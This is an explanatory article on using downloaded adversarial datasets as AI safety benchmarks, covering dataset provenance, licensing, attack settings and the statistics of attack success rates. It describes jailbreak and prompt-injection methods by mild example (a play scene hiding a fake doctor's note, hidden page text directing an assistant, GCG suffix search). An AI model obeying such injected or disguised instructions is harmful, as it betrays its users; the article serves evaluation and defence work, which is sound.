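# Using Third-Party Adversarial Datasets from the Web as Benchmarks: Provenance, Reproducibility and Verification

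## What are third-party adversarial datasets, and why use them?

An adversarial dataset is a collection of inputs created or chosen to make an AI system fail. Researchers use them because ordinary tests don't include deliberate attempts to break the system. On the AILuminate safety benchmark, several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" under standard use, but all the models tested did worse on prompts written to defeat their safeguards, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

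A third-party adversarial dataset is made by someone other than the evaluator, who usually downloads it from a research group's page or a hosting site such as Hugging Face. The evaluator sends each of its fixed items to the system under test, collects the responses and counts the failures. The dataset serves as a benchmark once several people run the same items under the same scoring rule.

### Four kinds of data

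A perturbed input is an ordinary input with a small, deliberate change. For example, an attacker might shift the color of each pixel in a photograph of a cat by an amount no viewer would notice, choosing the shifts so that an image classifier labels the picture "toaster". The correct answer has not changed, so failure is easy to recognize, provided the original label was right.

A plain harmful request openly asks for something the developer wants the model to refuse. A mild example is "Write a fake doctor's note so I can skip work." It contains no trick, so it tests only whether the model refuses when the purpose is obvious.

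A jailbreak prompt adds a trick to the request. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies, defines it as a prompt that attempts to violate the policies, filters and system instructions that constrain a model. For example, someone who wants the same doctor's note might ask for a scene from a play in which a character reads the finished note aloud.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* explains the term as hiding instructions in content that the model processes on someone else's behalf. For example, a recipe page might contain a line in white text, which the user never sees, telling any AI assistant to end its summary with the word "banana".

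One benchmark name can cover more than one of these, as with HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the HELM Safety leaderboard, which another Stanford group runs, sends each HarmBench request to the model directly, while the original evaluation wraps the requests in 16 attack methods and grades the replies with a different classifier. The leaderboard's HarmBench score therefore measures refusal of undisguised requests. A reader who takes it as a measure of resistance to jailbreaks will probably overestimate that resistance.

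Many collections also contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How do I stab a balloon to make it pop?" XSTest, the source of this example, mixes harmless prompts with similar unsafe ones to detect both excessive caution and unsafe compliance, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page.

### An attack and its outputs

Researchers publish both attack procedures and their outputs, and the difference matters to anyone downloading them. An attack procedure is a method, normally code, that takes a model and a goal and searches for an input that makes the model fail in the intended way. Its outputs are the adversarial inputs it found in one run.

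GCG, one of the best-known attacks on language models, appends a string to a request and repeatedly adjusts it, using the model's internal calculations to choose changes that make a compliant answer more likely. Someone with the GCG code can run it against any model whose internals are open, but a file of GCG strings contains only the results of attacking the model its maker used, and those strings cannot adjust to a new defense. Hong and colleagues released both a platform, PromptSecurity, that runs attacks and records the settings, and a dataset, JailbreakDB, that contains 445,752 jailbreak entries from 48 sources, each a pair of system and user prompts. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a public ranking for which the nonprofit runs 1,500 attacks against each model.

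An adversarial input's source model is the model it was made against, and the target model is the model or system now being tested. An input transfers when it also works on a model other than its source. Some datasets have no source model. Scale AI, for example, had its testers write 91.5% of the prompts for a now-retired leaderboard from scratch, without aiming at any particular model, so that the set would not accidentally favor one architecture.

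Attack settings are the choices that produced an input: the method, the source model, the limit on the size of the change, the number of steps or tries, the goal, and the rule for which items to keep. The last is easy to overlook, but a file of only the prompts that worked is a much harder test than a file of everything the attack tried.

The settings are based on a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Hong and colleagues divide attackers' knowledge into three levels. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, a gray-box attacker also sees limited signals such as the probabilities of words, and a white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute with them. For images, the threat model usually includes a perturbation budget, the largest change an attack may make. A common budget is 8/255, which means that no color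 value in any pixel may change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. In *Position*, a critique of safety testing for language models, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) argue that such precise budgets make image results easier to compare. They find no equivalent agreement for language models, which researchers mostly rank by how often a list of known attacks succeeds.

### How evaluators score the results

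The usual score for text is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the failure the attacker wanted. Image researchers more often report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst change the attacker is allowed to make.

An attack success rate should be reported with a definition of "attempt", which may mean a single prompt or a whole series. iAfrica reports tests in which, within 15 attacks, prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Both models would look safer if the rate were based on single attempts. Hong and colleagues treat every result as specific to a combination of model, attack, defense, sample of prompts and judge. Changing any of these can change the rate, even when the attack has the same name.

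The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. A simple rule is enough for a perturbed photograph, since the classifier either answered "cat" or did not. Judging an attack on a text model requires reading the reply and deciding whether it is harmful. Human readers are expensive, so most evaluators use another language model as the judge.

A judge's false positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it marks as harmful. (Evaluators also use the term for the model under test, where it means the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, a fault commonly called overrefusal.) Beyer and colleagues point out that even a small rate is a serious problem when an attack gets many tries, because every extra reply is another chance for a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, the chance of at least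 one false alarm after 60 harmless replies to variants of one request is $1 - 0.99^{60}$, or about 45%.

Automated judges can also err more on one model than on another. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a 2024 comparison by Guan and colleagues, which tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT dataset. The automated judge rated about 87.5% of o1's responses and about 78.9% of Claude's as safe. Human graders put the figures at 92% and 90%, which means that most of the gap came from the judge.

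Even with a perfect judge, the score is uncertain because any dataset is a sample of the attacks someone could have written. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If evaluators drew many samples of the same size and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successful attacks out of 150 prompts. The estimate is 50%, and its standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth, is

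$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{150}} \approx 0.041.$$

A range of roughly two standard errors on either side of the 50% result runs from about 42% to 58%, so a second model that scored 45% on the same prompts might be no safer than the first. The range narrows only with the square root of the sample size, so halving its width takes four times as many prompts. Commonly used safety datasets contain just 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some published evaluations have used as few as 40. With 40 prompts, the range around a 50% result would be about 34% to 66%.

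According to Beyer and colleagues' reading of the published chart, o1 properly answered 232 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 222. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 12% of the time, so this result isn't enough to tell which model refuses harmless prompts more often.

The interval is also a best case because it assumes the prompts are independent draws from the attacks that matter, and downloaded prompts often are not. AdvBench, one of the most popular sets, consists mainly of prompts with a highly repetitive structure, and a hundred variations on one request give an evaluator less information than a hundred different requests.

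### The case for downloading

The most obvious reason to use these datasets is that they save compute. By Beyer and colleagues' count, GCG at its default settings of 500 steps with 512 candidates each needs 256,000 forward passes for each prompt, a forward pass being one run of the model over its input. Their own experiments used 250 steps, which would halve the figure. PAIR, a less demanding attack in which one language model rewrites prompts to break another, takes up to 60,000. Testing a stored prompt takes one reply, or about 500 forward passes at the usual reply length, plus the judging. Some passes use more compute than others, so these ratios are rough, but a university group without the compute to run GCG on a thousand requests can easily run a thousand stored prompts.

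Comparability may matter more in the long run. If every evaluator writes new attacks, nobody can tell whether a lower score reflects a safer model or a weaker attack. Beyer and colleagues observe that even leading AI companies with large internal test sets report results on public ones to allow comparison with academic work. In November 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues argued more broadly for standard public tests in *HELM Safety*, where they ran five existing benchmarks on 24 models. Their table of earlier coverage lists 24 models, 13 of which had no published result on any of the five benchmarks from either the models' developers or the benchmarks' makers.

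Third-party datasets also give an evaluation some independence from the model's developer. Most published figures on model safety come from developers' own testing, and a developer who writes the test can, even without bad intent, write one that the model passes. Using a dataset from elsewhere removes that problem, though the evaluator still relies on whoever wrote the items.

Finally, an evaluator can use stored inputs without access to a model's internals. GCG is a white-box attack that needs the model's parameters, which the companies behind the strongest proprietary models do not release. But anyone with an account can paste a string that GCG found on an open model into a proprietary one, though it may not work there.

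### A current example

Evaluators now build prominent rankings largely from such data. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, introduced a Safety Index that combines four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with one that the benchmarking company developed itself. Its own evaluation, AA-Safety-Adversarial, tests whether a model's refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques.

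*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is a well-documented dataset of 500 adversarial prompts that experts wrote about threats to national security and public safety. Each prompt comes with a short list of yes-or-no questions for grading the reply. According to Scale Labs, each adversarial prompt also has a harmless counterpart, and a panel of language models grades the replies. Scale's own leaderboard also uses a private portion of the dataset, so its scores may differ from those obtained with the public prompts alone.

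The index is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Without the second measure, a model that refused everything would rank first. Artificial Analysis limits this first version to harms that nearly everyone condemns, leaving out matters of judgment such as bias. It tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on local machines without safety classifiers. This choice is defensible because an attacker would encounter the models under those conditions, but it means that a proprietary model's score may include the effect of filters its developer has added, while an open-weight model's score reflects only the model itself.

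The index also has ties to the industry it ranks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the index incorporates a risk taxonomy developed by the two companies. NVIDIA also makes its own models. Scale, which produced FORTRESS, is one of the supporting partners. These ties are a reason to ask who wrote each part of the index, though they don't show that the scores are wrong.

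Other evaluators keep their benchmark items private. Gray Swan does this for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on leading models, so that the items stay out of training data. Outsiders can read the scores but cannot rerun the test.

### What may be missing from the download

People who run an attack themselves know where the original inputs came from, which settings they chose and whether the attack worked, but a downloaded file may include none of this information.

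An adversarial dataset found on the web may have no named author, or it may name an author whose work someone else has since edited. It may also omit the settings used to produce the prompts, so the evaluator can't tell whether they represent a determined attacker or a quick demonstration. There may be no record that each prompt made some model fail and that the failure was genuine. If an evaluator runs 150 prompts from such a dataset and the target model fails on three, the model may be robust, or most of the prompts may never have worked on any model.

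## Where did the data come from?

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who made and changed them, and how. Datasets mostly lose it through routine copying, cleaning and merging. One person uploads a copy under a shorter name, another deletes duplicates and entries that look broken, and someone else merges the result with a dozen other files. Each may have acted sensibly and even described the changes, but these notes tend to stay on each person's own page, so whoever downloads the last file gets a column of prompts and perhaps a word or two about the source.

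A benchmark score describes performance on a particular set of items. If two evaluators use the same name for different sets, their scores aren't comparable, and they might not notice.

### Two datasets called AdvBench

Chen and colleagues released the AdvBench dataset in 2022. It contains texts for testing classifiers, which are programs that sort messages into categories. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses the dataset to evaluate an attack on classifiers and lists four tasks: detecting spam, toxic language, disinformation and sensitive information. An attack succeeds if, for example, a reworded spam message gets past the spam detector.

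Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) also used the name AdvBench for a very different dataset, of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful instructions, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the paper that introduced GCG. For a string, the attacker must make a language model produce that exact text. For an instruction, any response that attempts to comply counts as a success. A "90% attack success rate on AdvBench" could therefore mean that reworded spam usually got past a filter, or that a chatbot usually tried to comply with harmful requests.

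At least one paper has mixed up the two AdvBench datasets. *LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a new set of questions about crimes and compares it with earlier benchmarks. Its comparison table credits AdvBench to Zou and colleagues and lists 520 questions, written by a language model. Its appendix also gives AdvBench 520 questions, but credits it to Chen and colleagues and traces the contents to Amazon reviews, the SpamAssassin email collection and other public sources of text for classifiers. The appendix therefore combines the size of Zou and colleagues' dataset with the sources of Chen and colleagues' dataset. A reader who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the 520 harmful requests came from sources such as product reviews and email.

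The mix-up probably did not affect the paper's measurements. Tseng and colleagues compared the wording of prompts about political campaigns and found similarities of up to 0.98 in AdvBench, against at most 0.71 in their own set. The AdvBench prompts almost certainly came from the collection of harmful instructions. The comparison table is more doubtful. It lists 5 types of crime for AdvBench and 76 for LJ-Bench, but the appendix also attributes 5 classification tasks to Chen and colleagues' data, so the AdvBench row may describe parts of both datasets.

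A reader can tell the two versions apart by opening the file. Chen and colleagues' version pairs texts with categories, while Zou and colleagues' version consists of strings and instructions.

### Clean images with an adversarial name

Papers on image attacks often use pictures from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defenses at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) treat these pictures as clean and make their own adversarial versions of them, although the competition's topic might suggest that the pictures were already adversarial. They call the collection the "ImageNet-compatible dataset", after ImageNet, the large set of labeled photographs that many classifiers learn from.

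For each comparison, they kept 500 images that every system being compared had classified correctly before any attack, so each classifier would score 100% on those files as downloaded. After a standard attack with a budget of 4/255, one of the classifiers, an ordinary ResNet-50, got all 500 wrong. Someone who trusted the competition's name and ran a classifier on the original files would measure its ordinary accuracy and might report that as robustness.

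The filter also means that two teams could accurately cite the NIPS 2017 data without having tested on the same images. Wang and colleagues kept images based on the models they were comparing, so a team that applied the same rule to other models would keep different images.

### Second-hand descriptions

Errors also enter when authors describe each other's datasets. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) introduced JBB-Behaviors, a set of 100 harmful requests with a field giving each request's source. The JailbreakBench team wrote 55 of the requests, took 18 from AdvBench, and took 27 from HarmBench and the Trojan Detection Challenge, a related competition held in 2023. *TwinBreak* (Krauß, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2025) instead reports that the team wrote 45 and took 55 from HarmBench. It seems to swap the numbers of original and reused requests, and it omits AdvBench.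 Checking the total would not catch the mistake, because 45 and 55 also add up to 100.

The source of the data matters here because Krauß and colleagues developed their method on 100 HarmBench requests and then tested it on JailbreakBench, which they describe as containing only unseen requests. They say that more than half of JailbreakBench came from HarmBench, but according to the original account, at most 27 requests did. Either way, some test requests may also have been used in development, and only comparing the development and test lists would show how many.

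Original papers can need correcting too. The first version of the JailbreakBench paper stated that HarmBench had not released its jailbreak prompts. Chao and colleagues later added a note that the prompts had been available since February 26, 2024, but old copies of the paper lack this correction.

The size of even a well-known dataset varies between sources. The table below compares two papers' descriptions with the number of rows under each dataset's name in JailbreakDB, the merged collection introduced earlier. MaliciousInstruct and MasterKey are smaller sets of harmful requests.

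| Dataset | Tseng and colleagues | Krauß and colleagues | Rows under that name in JailbreakDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | 520 | 515 |
| HarmBench | 510 | 400 in the main text, 200 in the appendix | 411 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 100 | 100 | 55 |
| StrongREJECT | not listed | 313 | 238 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 100 | not listed | 100 |
| MasterKey | 45 | not listed | 3 |

Some of these differences have innocent explanations. Krauß and colleagues, for instance, used only 200 HarmBench requests because related work had done so. But "we tested on HarmBench" could refer to any of four dataset sizes, so an evaluator who wants to compare results needs the list of items. Arithmetic can also reveal an error in a dataset's description. Tseng and colleagues say MasterKey has 5 questions for each of 10 types, which would make 50, but they name only nine types, which fits their total of 45.

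JailbreakDB has 55 rows for JBB-Behaviors, exactly the number of requests that Chao and colleagues wrote themselves. JailbreakDB most likely removed the other 45 as duplicates of requests already present under older names. That would be sensible for a merged collection, but anyone who filters it for "JBB-Behaviors" would then get little more than half of the benchmark, without the borrowed requests, and couldn't compare the resulting score with published ones.

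### What JailbreakDB keeps and loses

Hong and colleagues built JailbreakDB from the data released with the studies they surveyed. Each row has a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model), a user prompt and three other columns. One marks the row as a jailbreak attempt or as benign, another shows whether the prompt uses a trick or is a plain harmful request, and the last gives the source. Plain harmful requests count as jailbreak attempts here, so the total of 445,752 is larger than the number of jailbreak prompts in the narrower sense used so far.

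The source column helps, and many merged files lack one, but each entry is only a short label that may name a dataset, a collection of several datasets or an attack method. For example, "AdvBench" is a dataset, while "GCG" is an attack method, and the label doesn't identify who ran it or against which model. "Handcraft" and "GPT Rewrite" describe how someone wrote the prompts. Hong and colleagues cite the same reference for these two labels and four others, which suggests that all six came through a single intermediate collection. One of the other four is "hh-rlhf", the name of a dataset that Anthropic released.

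The file has no column for the source model, the attack settings, the date, the source's version, its license or whether the prompt ever worked. Hong and colleagues' platform records such details for new tests, but much of this information may no longer exist for prompts that other people made years earlier.

A dataset's labels can mislead readers about where its prompts came from. JailbreakDB labels 21 rows as AutoPrompt, an algorithm that searches automatically for effective prompts, and cites the paper that introduced the algorithm. But the rows match archived outputs that the HarmBench team released from its own implementation, before fixing it. Five of the rows correspond to runs marked "missing_system_prompt". An evaluator who found that these prompts rarely worked might conclude that AutoPrompt is a weak attack, when the outdated implementation could be the reason.

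Hong and colleagues worked this out and documented it in an appendix, along with similar cases. For example, the 1,794 rows labeled "Safe-RLHF" match a reduced version of that dataset included in another team's evaluation toolkit. Some of the benign data can be traced only as far as OpenHermes, a large collection whose documentation does not identify the original page for one of its parts. Someone who downloads only the data file will not see this careful documentation.

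A missing label is also weak evidence that a source is absent. HackAPrompt was a public contest in 2023 whose entrants wrote prompts to make language models ignore their instructions, and other people have since repackaged the entries. None of the 48 source labels in JailbreakDB's jailbreak portion refers to the contest, so Hong and colleagues probably did not add its data directly. Entries could still have arrived inside one of the merged collections. To check, an evaluator would have to search the file for the text of known entries. An exact search might miss a copy, because someone cleaning the contest data may have stripped spaces, cut the surrounding instructions or kept only the successful attempts.

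Merging changes the mix of attacks as well. The four largest sources (WildJailbreak, ReNeLLM, FuzzLLM and TrickLLM) supply 362,653 of the jailbreak rows, or about 81%. The rows labeled "GCG" and "EnsembleGCG" number 234 in all. A random sample of 150 jailbreak rows would contain about 122 from the big four and would most likely include no row with either GCG label, since the expected number is

$$150 \times \frac{234}{445{,}752} \approx 0.08.$$

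A score on such a sample would mostly measure resistance to the prompt styles of four sources. For tests of defenses, Hong and colleagues recommend sampling as evenly as possible across sources, reporting a result for each, and averaging those results with equal weight. This is good advice, but the average still depends on how the labels divide the data. The reference shared by six labels would count six times, while WildJailbreak, with 134,778 rows, would count once.

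### Licenses

A license is the rights holder's permission to use a work on stated terms. Tseng and colleagues chose the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 license for LJ-Bench. This license lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the data, even commercially, provided that they credit the source and indicate their changes. Someone who merges such a dataset into a larger file and drops the authors' names breaks the license's terms.

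Hong and colleagues ask people who reuse JailbreakDB to respect the licenses and terms of the original sources. To do so, users must trace each label to a particular release and find its terms. This is manageable for "AdvBench", but for the 124 prompts labeled "Handcraft", users must first find out who wrote them. Users need to check the original terms even if a merged collection's download page lists a license, because the compiler can license only what the compiler owns or has permission to pass on.

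Many datasets on the web have no license, and people sometimes list these as "public domain", which means nearly the opposite. In most countries, copyright arises automatically when someone creates an original work, without any notice or registration. If the author says nothing, they keep the rights, and nobody else has general permission to copy, adapt or redistribute the work. A work is in the public domain when copyright has expired, never applied, or the author has given it up, for example with the Creative Commons CC0 dedication.

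Some uses of an unlicensed dataset can still be lawful. Some prompts are too short or too ordinary for copyright to protect. In many countries it is unclear whether copyright protects machine-written text, and Tseng and colleagues list several of the older benchmarks as written by language models. Exceptions for research or fair use may cover a private test. A hosting site's terms may also let its users view a file or copy it within the site. All of these depend on the country, the text and the use. An evaluator who intends to republish the prompts, edited or not, has the most reason to ask the author for permission.

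### What datasheets and metadata record

A datasheet is a set of written answers to standard questions about a dataset, in a format that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed. The questions cover why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed the data, and who maintains it.

*TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, documents how its data was made. Its creators split public datasets into parts, trained several classifiers on some parts, and attacked those classifiers with texts from the rest, using two public toolkits, OpenAttack and TextAttack. They released only the altered texts that changed the attacked classifier's answer, and had people check the quality of the texts. Knowing that they discarded the failures keeps readers from making the common mistake of treating the file's 100% success rate as a measure of how often the attacks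 work.

According to its datasheet, the LJ-Bench download includes both the 630 original questions and an enlarged set of 13,029, which Tseng and colleagues made by substituting synonyms and by translating questions into other languages and back. Someone who found only the larger file might treat it as 13,029 separate tests and calculate a margin of error of about 1 percentage point for a 50% success rate. If variants of one question nearly always get the same result, the file provides only about as much evidence as 630 questions, and the margin is closer to 4 points.

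Croissant is a format for recording similar information in a file that software can read. It describes a dataset's files and fields, and can record its creators, license and version. Programs can use it to load the data correctly, and search engines can use it to list the dataset. It can also hold content hashes, which let users check that a file has not changed. LJ-Bench comes with both a datasheet and a Croissant file.

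Neither format proves that its contents are true, because dataset makers fill in the answers themselves. Software can check that a Croissant file's license field has an entry, but not that the person who entered it had the right to grant the license. LJ-Bench is better documented than most and includes a datasheet for its own data, yet the next appendix in the same paper contains the confused account of AdvBench. People usually know their own data better than other people's, so their descriptions of other datasets deserve less trust.

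Some claims in a datasheet can be tested. If TCAB's attacked classifiers are available, anyone can run the released texts through them and see whether the predictions change. A claim that nobody discarded inconvenient items is much harder to test, since the missing items leave no trace in the file. A datasheet also describes only the release it was written for, so its answers may no longer be true of a copy that someone else has filtered, renamed or merged.

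## What does a score mean when the attack settings are unknown?

Attack software holds all of its settings while it runs, but the file it produces may contain none of them. *Foolbox* (2017) introduced a Python toolbox for attacking image classifiers. Its code kept the model, the definition of success, the distance measure, the original input and its label in one object, but by default it returned only the altered input. A researcher who saved and uploaded that output would have published adversarial images with no record of how they were made.

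Anyone who downloads an adversarial dataset without its attack settings can still count the target model's errors. But 150 errors in 1,000 images might come from a weak attack that did surprisingly well, which would suggest the model is fragile, or from a very strong attack that mostly failed, which would suggest it is robust.

### Settings for images

| Setting | What it determines | Usual effect on the target's accuracy |
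|---|---|---|
| Method | How the attack searches for a harmful change | A better search finds more errors, so accuracy falls |
| Source model | Which model the maker attacked | Accuracy is usually lowest when the target is the source model or resembles it |
| Norm | How to measure the size of a change | Either way, because the same number permits different changes |
| Epsilon | The largest change allowed | A larger budget lowers accuracy |
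| Steps | How often the attack refines its change | More steps lower accuracy on the source model, up to a point; on other models they can help or hurt the attack |
| Restarts | How often the attack begins again from a new starting point | More restarts lower accuracy |
| Goal | Whether the attack seeks any wrong answer (untargeted) or one chosen answer (targeted) | Untargeted attacks usually cause more errors |

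Implementations of the same attack can differ greatly in strength. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks, scoring each by how close it came to the best result of all the attacks combined. One was APGD, a self-adjusting version of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps toward a wrong answer and pulls the image back whenever it exceeds the budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, APGD scored 90.9% with code from one library and 26% with code from another. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts. "Made with APGD" could therefore describe a nearly optimal attack or a poor one, so a useful record also names the library and its version.

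Changing only the number of starting points an attack uses can greatly change a model's score. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) reports that one model on its public leaderboard had 18.50% robust accuracy under the standard set of attacks. Rerunning one of those attacks, which tries random changes, from 30 starting points instead of one lowered the figure to 7.40%. Images saved from the earlier run would have made the model look more than twice as robust.

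An epsilon means little without its norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single color value, while the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. For CIFAR-10, with color values scaled from 0 to 1, RobustBench uses a budget of 8/255 under $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 under $\ell_2$. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 color values, and moving every one of them by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ size of

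$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74,$$

more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget. On the other hand, an attacker could spend that whole $\ell_2$ budget on one color value and move it by half the scale, about 16 times the $\ell_\infty$ limit. If a reader took "epsilon = 0.5" to be an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it would allow an attacker to turn any picture into plain gray.

*ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of photographs with a small, conspicuous square pasted on, reports results that depend on both the source model and the attack's goal. Two ordinary classifiers, ResNet18 and GoogLeNet, each classified 69.7% of the clean photographs correctly. With the patches added, ResNet18's accuracy fell to 28.9% and GoogLeNet's to 46.9%. Pintor and colleagues had optimized the patches against ResNet18 and two other models, but not against GoogLeNet, which probably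 explains much of the gap. Without a record of the source models, GoogLeNet would just look more robust.

These patches are targeted, meaning each is designed to produce one particular label, such as "banana". They lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained to resist attacks from 64.1% to 48.6%, but produced the intended label only 0.3% of the time. An evaluator would report a nearly perfect defense if they counted only the intended label, but a loss of 15.5 percentage points if they counted every error.

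### Settings for prompts

Adversarial prompts have no agreed norm or epsilon, but the attack method and source model matter for the same reasons as with images. The system prompt, the number of tries and the judge also matter.

A system prompt can weaken or strengthen an attack. If the dataset's maker attacked a model with no system prompt and the evaluator tests one whose system prompt stresses refusal, the evaluator's success rate will probably be lower. Some attacks also depend on a system prompt that the attacker wrote, so an evaluator who enters only the user message runs a weaker attack.

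The number of tries affects what a claim of success means. Suppose a prompt succeeds 5% of the time, because the model's replies vary at random. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%.$$

Suppose each prompt has a 5% chance of working each time it is sent. A dataset maker who sends many such prompts 20 times each will see about 64% of them work at least once. The maker could keep only those and truthfully write that every prompt in the file has broken the model. An evaluator who sends each prompt in the file once to the same model would see about 5% succeed.

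If the dataset's maker used a judge to decide which prompts to keep, that judge's errors also affect the evaluator's results. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate prompts really work. A judge that recognizes all 50 but also passes 5% of the 950 failures adds about 48 ineffective prompts, nearly half of the finished file. These make a target look safer than it is.

### Stored images give only an upper bound

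Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ an input, $y$ its correct label and $\Delta$ the set of changes that the threat model allows. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy is then

$$\text{RA}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbb{1}\left[f(x+\delta)=y\right]\right].$$

For a single input, the minimum is 1 if the classifier answers correctly under every allowed change and 0 otherwise. The expected value is the average of these minimums over all inputs.

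A stored dataset normally contains just one change, $\delta_i$, for each input $x_i$. If $\delta_i$ is one of the allowed changes, the minimum cannot exceed the result for $\delta_i$. Averaging over the $n$ inputs in the file gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i\right].$$

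The left side is the robust accuracy on those inputs, and the right side is the score on the stored images. A score of 75% therefore means that robust accuracy on the same inputs is at most 75%. It could be zero, because other allowed changes might make the model misclassify every input whose stored version it classified correctly.

Attacking the target directly also gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues explain that computing the exact value is generally infeasible, so their leaderboard runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. But because these attacks work against the target itself, their bound is usually much closer to the true value than one obtained with images made for another model.

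The derivation requires every $\delta_i$ to belong to $\Delta$, and nobody can check this without knowing the budget. Suppose a target misclassifies 400 of 1,000 stored images whose changes range up to 16/255. Its robust accuracy on those inputs is at most 60% at any budget of 16/255 or more, since a larger budget also allows the smaller changes. This limit may not hold at 8/255, because some of the errors may have needed a larger change. If the file gives no epsilon, the evaluator cannot tell which budgets the 60% limit applies to.

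An evaluator who has the clean originals can correct the bound. Suppose the target gets all 1,000 originals right, and 100 of its 400 errors come from changes no larger than 8/255. Those 100 inputs are certainly breakable at 8/255. For images whose change exceeds that budget, the evaluator can use the result on the original instead, because making no change is always allowed. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore at most 90%.

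### When the maker publishes only the successes

Suppose an attack fools its source model on 600 of 1,000 images, and the dataset's maker releases only those 600. The target model, which classifies all 1,000 clean images correctly, gets 150 of the released images wrong, so it scores 450 out of 600, or 75%.

The altered versions of the other 400 images are missing. The target's accuracy under the attack on the full set could be anywhere from 45% (450 out of 1,000), if it would have misclassified all of them, to 85% (850 out of 1,000), if it would have classified them all correctly. The true value is probably nearer 85%, since changes that failed on the source model are usually less likely to work on another, but readers cannot confirm this from the published file.

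Selection also distorts comparisons between models. The source model classified 40% of all 1,000 attacked images correctly, but it scores 0% on the 600 released images because the maker kept only those that fooled it. That selection alone would put the source model last on a leaderboard.

The range of possible accuracies on the full set of attacked images can be calculated only if the file gives the size of that set. Suppose the maker attacked $N$ images and released $n$, and the target, correct on every clean image, gets $e$ of the released ones wrong. Its accuracy on the full set then lies between $(n-e)/N$ and $(N-e)/N$. With the same 600 released images and 150 errors, but 60,000 attacked images, the range would run from 0.75% to 99.75%.

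Researchers normally keep only successful attacks. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, collected 3,000 successful images for each pairing of an attack with a source model. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, also used only successful attacks. Both teams wanted to study how attacks alter images, so failures would have been of little use to them. Leaving out failures becomes a problem when someone reuses the images as a benchmark and forgets that they were selected this way.

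### Separating attack errors from ordinary ones

Most classifiers make mistakes on clean images, so some errors on altered images are not caused by the attack. Suppose a target misclassifies 300 of 1,000 altered images, and its clean accuracy on the same photographs is 76%, or 240 errors. The attack caused at least 60 errors, which is the correct count if all 240 images stayed wrong after the change. If some of them became right, the attack caused more than 60, up to 300 if all of them did.

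An evaluator needs the original images to tell how many errors the attack caused. With them, the evaluator can run the target model on both versions of each image and count the images it got right before the change and wrong after it.

Two of the classifiers that Pintor and colleagues tested had 49.5% accuracy on patched images. On clean photographs, one had 62.5% accuracy and the other 68.4%, so the patches lowered their accuracy by 13.0 and 18.9 points respectively. The two are equally accurate under this attack, which may be what a buyer cares about, but the attack did more damage to the second. Someone with only the patched images would miss this difference and call the two equally robust.

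For jailbreaks, the plain request is the equivalent of the clean original. If a model already answers the plain request, its answer to the disguised version is not evidence that the jailbreak worked.

### Reading settings from pairs of images

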